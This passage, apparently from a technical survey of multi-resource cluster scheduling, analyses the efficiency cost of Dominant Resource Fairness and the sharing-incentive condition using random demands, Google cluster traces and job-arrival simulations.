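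A simple calculation shows that DRF overtakes UNB at $\alpha=(5-\sqrt{17})/2$, or about 0.44, which fits the experiment. Non-dominant demands average 1/2, so guaranteeing everyone $1/n$ leaves $\alpha/2$ of resource 1 and $(1-\alpha)/2$ of resource 2. Unless α is very small, UNB turns all of the spare resource 2 into welfare, for a total of $1+(1-\alpha)/2$. Setting this equal to DRF's welfare, $2/(2-\alpha)$, gives the crossover point.

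### Why random demands are easier than the worst case

The same two remainders limit what any SI rule can gain. Each extra unit of welfare uses at least one unit of somebody's dominant resource, so welfare cannot exceed

$$1+\frac{\alpha}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}=\frac32.$$

Dividing this by DRF's welfare gives a ratio of at most $\tfrac34(2-\alpha)$, three quarters of DRF's worst-case ratio at the same α. In the worst case, the guaranteed shares leave $1-\alpha$ of resource 2 unallocated. With random demands, the majority also need a considerable amount of that resource, so only half as much is left over, and DRF allocates some of it.

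The same approach shows how much of the loss in Joe-Wong and colleagues' average-case result comes from SI. In their large random populations, the highest welfare possible under SI tends to $(m+1)/2$. The guaranteed shares leave $(m-1)/(2m)$ of each resource unused, and a large population includes users who need almost only one resource and can use what is left of it.

| Very large random populations | Two resources | Three resources |
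|---|---|---|
| Welfare optimum | 2 | 3 |
| Best SI allocation | 1.5 | 2 |
| Welfare under DRF | 1.333 | 1.5 |
| Price of SI | 1.333 | 1.5 |
| Best SI allocation ÷ DRF | 1.125 | 1.333 |

With two resources, the best SI allocation can also be envy-free in the limit. SI therefore accounts for most of the loss under DRF, and an experiment that uses the fair optimum as its benchmark omits the loss from SI. Convergence to these limits is slow because it depends on users with very small non-dominant demands. If no demand is below 0.01, as in Lou and Luo's experiment, the fair optimum at α = 0.5 reaches at most about 1.48.

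These losses persist in large populations, whereas the relative loss from max-min fairness disappears in Glazner and Leshem's model of indivisible goods with random values, where different users want different goods. With random demand vectors, the average user still needs half as much of the second resource as of the first, and the guaranteed shares of all these users together take up three quarters of the cluster.

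### Google cluster traces

For the second experiment, both teams used the CPU and memory demands of tasks submitted to Google clusters, taken from traces documented in 2011. They normalised the demands and randomly drew 10 to 100 demand vectors to serve as users.

Bei and colleagues found that UNB and BAL* beat DRF by more than 10% in both welfare and utilisation, with little difference between the two. Lou and Luo's newer rules, ASF2 and CRB, came closer to the fair optimum than all earlier rules at every population size. CRB's average ratio fell from about 1.011 with 10 users to 1.002 with 100, while its guarantee falls from 1.1 to 1.01. The measured loss was far below the guarantee throughout but fell more slowly, shrinking by a factor of about 4.5 as the population grew tenfold.

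The mixture of demands explains why DRF does much better here than in its worst case. About 66.6% of the tasks need mainly CPU, and their normalised memory demand averages 0.417. The others need mainly memory, and their CPU demand averages 0.537. In a large population with these averages, guaranteeing everyone $1/n$ leaves

$$0.334\times(1-0.537)\approx0.155\ \text{of the CPUs},\qquad 0.666\times(1-0.417)\approx0.388\ \text{of the memory}.$$

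No SI allocation can then have welfare above 1.543. DRF's welfare is $1/0.845$, or about 1.183, and it leaves 28% of the memory idle. The fair optimum is therefore at most 1.30 times DRF's welfare, compared with a worst-case ratio of 1.67 for this α. Since UNB and BAL* improve on DRF by more than 10%, the fair optimum on this workload is typically between about 1.1 and 1.3 times DRF's welfare.

The averages also explain why ASF2 does well. The spare CPU is only about 0.4 times the spare memory, so BAL* adds about 0.4 units of welfare to the CPU users for every unit it adds to the memory users. ASF2 lowers that ratio to about 0.23, which leaves more of the scarce CPU for memory users who can gain a lot of welfare from a little of it.

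Populations of independently sampled tasks may vary less than those in a real cluster. With 100 draws, the minority share nearly always falls between 0.24 and 0.43. A real user submits many similar tasks, and a few departments can dominate a cluster for hours. If most tasks need CPU and memory in the same proportion while a few need almost only one of the two, the cluster looks more like the worst-case examples. An average over 1,000 random samples gives almost no weight to such a case.

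Neither experiment measures the price of fairness. With the averages above, SI alone keeps welfare below 1.543. The welfare optimum could approach 2 if the sample contains one task that needs almost only CPU and another that needs almost only memory.

Both teams also treat the demands recorded in the traces as true. This is reasonable for the rules in their experiments, which are all truthful, but an operator who adopted the fair optimum might not get the welfare that the benchmark assumes if users overstated their needs. The traces can't be used to estimate how often users would do this, because the requests were made under another scheduler and overstating depends on what users know about each other and how much they stand to gain.

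### Experiments that count jobs

Joe-Wong and colleagues compared DRF with their two adjustable families of rules, FDS, which is based on dominant shares, and GFJ, which is based on numbers of jobs. They used the familiar cluster with 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory and varied the memory that each of user 2's jobs needs from 1 GB to 13 GB. Their benchmark was the largest number of jobs the cluster could finish with no fairness condition. Solving their model for three of these memory requirements, with their value of $\beta=2$ for the fairness parameter, gives the following numbers of jobs.

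| Memory per job of user 2 | Most jobs possible | DRF | FDS | GFJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 5.73 | 5.00 | 5.49 | 5.20 |
| 3 GB | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 13 GB | 4.50 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.50 |

Joe-Wong and colleagues put the advantage of FDS and GFJ over DRF at about 15% when the users' demands differ most. The exact solutions for 1 GB give smaller advantages of about 10% for FDS and 4% for GFJ.

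The largest losses occur at 13 GB, where the two users need CPU and memory in almost the same proportions. DRF finishes only 65% of the jobs that the cluster could finish, but it loses nothing in the sum of dominant shares. Both users need mainly memory, so SI requires an equal split of it, but user 2's jobs each take more than three times as much memory as user 1's. The whole loss therefore comes from SI and the difference in job size, and no other rule that satisfies SI could avoid it. GFJ does even worse because it moves towards equal numbers of jobs, which gives more memory to the user with the larger jobs.

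In another test with up to ten users, each job needed 2 CPUs and a random amount of memory. All the rules used every CPU, but with many users DRF left more memory idle than FDS and GFJ did.

In Jiang and Wu's example, DRF finishes 15 tasks. They compare this with the 25 tasks that user 2, whose tasks are smaller, could finish alone. Both users need mainly bandwidth, so no allocation that satisfies the sharing incentive (SI) can finish more than 15 tasks.

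The paper then varies user 2's memory demand from 1 to 8 units per task. DRF finishes 15 tasks throughout because bandwidth remains the only resource that runs out. Under the paper's own rule, which also considers each user's second most important resource, the total falls from 22.8 tasks to 15. The total is higher at low memory demand because user 1 gets less, finishing 0.56 tasks instead of the 2.5 that an equal split would allow. DRF satisfies SI and the other rule does not, so the difference in totals measures the welfare lost by keeping SI as much as any weakness of DRF.

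### Jobs that come and go

All of these experiments fix the set of users. In a real cluster, jobs leave when they finish, and users care how long that takes. Bonald and Roberts simulated jobs arriving and leaving to compare DRF with proportional fairness (PF), but did not compute an optimum. They measured the *service rate*, which is the average job size divided by the average completion time. It equals 1 when jobs never have to share the cluster. With a single resource, both rules give a service rate of 1 minus the load, so jobs in a cluster that is 90% busy run at a tenth of full speed on average.

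In the main simulations, half the job types have (CPU, memory) demands of (1, 1/10) and the other half (1/10, 1). When both types arrive equally often, jobs finish faster under PF than under DRF, mainly at high load. When CPU jobs arrive three times as often, the memory jobs gain and the CPU jobs lose almost nothing, which agrees with the heavy-traffic calculation. Results are similar with four job types and in some simulations with three resources.

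PF has an advantage under balanced traffic because, even when both types of job arrive equally often, chance usually makes one type more numerous at any given moment. Suppose six CPU jobs and four memory jobs are running. DRF gives every job a dominant share of 1/6.4, which uses all the CPUs but only 72% of the memory. PF uses up both resources, and its total of dominant shares is 16% higher. With five jobs of each type, the two rules give the same allocation.

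Both rules can sustain the same traffic, so over a long period they finish the same number of jobs, even when they differ by 16% at one moment. Jobs stay longer under DRF, more of them run at once, and the mix of jobs changes until the cluster finishes them as fast as they arrive. A static welfare ratio therefore cannot be converted directly into a completion time or a number of finished jobs.

When the memory jobs also need a lot of CPU, with demands of (1/2, 1), they run much faster under PF than under DRF, even at low load, but the CPU jobs run slightly more slowly. With one job of each type, DRF gives each a dominant share of 0.67, while PF gives about 0.53 to the CPU job and 0.95 to the memory job.

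Bonald and Roberts repeated the comparison with tasks that cannot be split. Each job had 500 tasks, and an otherwise empty cluster could run 100 of them at a time. As a job nears its end, it has too few tasks left to fill the cluster. With highly variable task lengths, this shortage reduced the service rate at low load to 0.54 under both rules. With more regular task lengths, the results were much closer to those for divisible tasks. PF kept its advantage in both cases.

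Even this simulation treats the cluster as one large pool. In practice a task must usually fit on a single machine. Ten machines with 4 CPUs each have 40 CPUs, which as a single pool could run 13 tasks that need 3 CPUs each, but the separate machines can run only ten. This loss occurs under any sharing rule, and a scheduler can reduce it only by choosing which tasks to place together. Lou and Luo count the packing scheduler of Grandl and colleagues (2014) among many designs that gain efficiency by relaxing or rebalancing DRF's fairness objective, generally sacrificing truthfulness. Comparing such schedulers with DRF mixes the effects of better packing with those of a different fairness rule, so it does not measure the price of fairness.

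Bonald and Roberts also simulated a cluster in which all the CPU jobs claimed more memory than they needed and the scheduler set that memory aside. With the largest claim, 0.53 instead of 0.1 per unit of CPU, the cluster could keep up with only 72% of the traffic it could otherwise handle. The CPU jobs themselves became slower under both PF and DRF. Because DRF is truthful, a user cannot gain from such a claim, but users who overestimate their needs by mistake can still reduce the traffic the cluster can handle.
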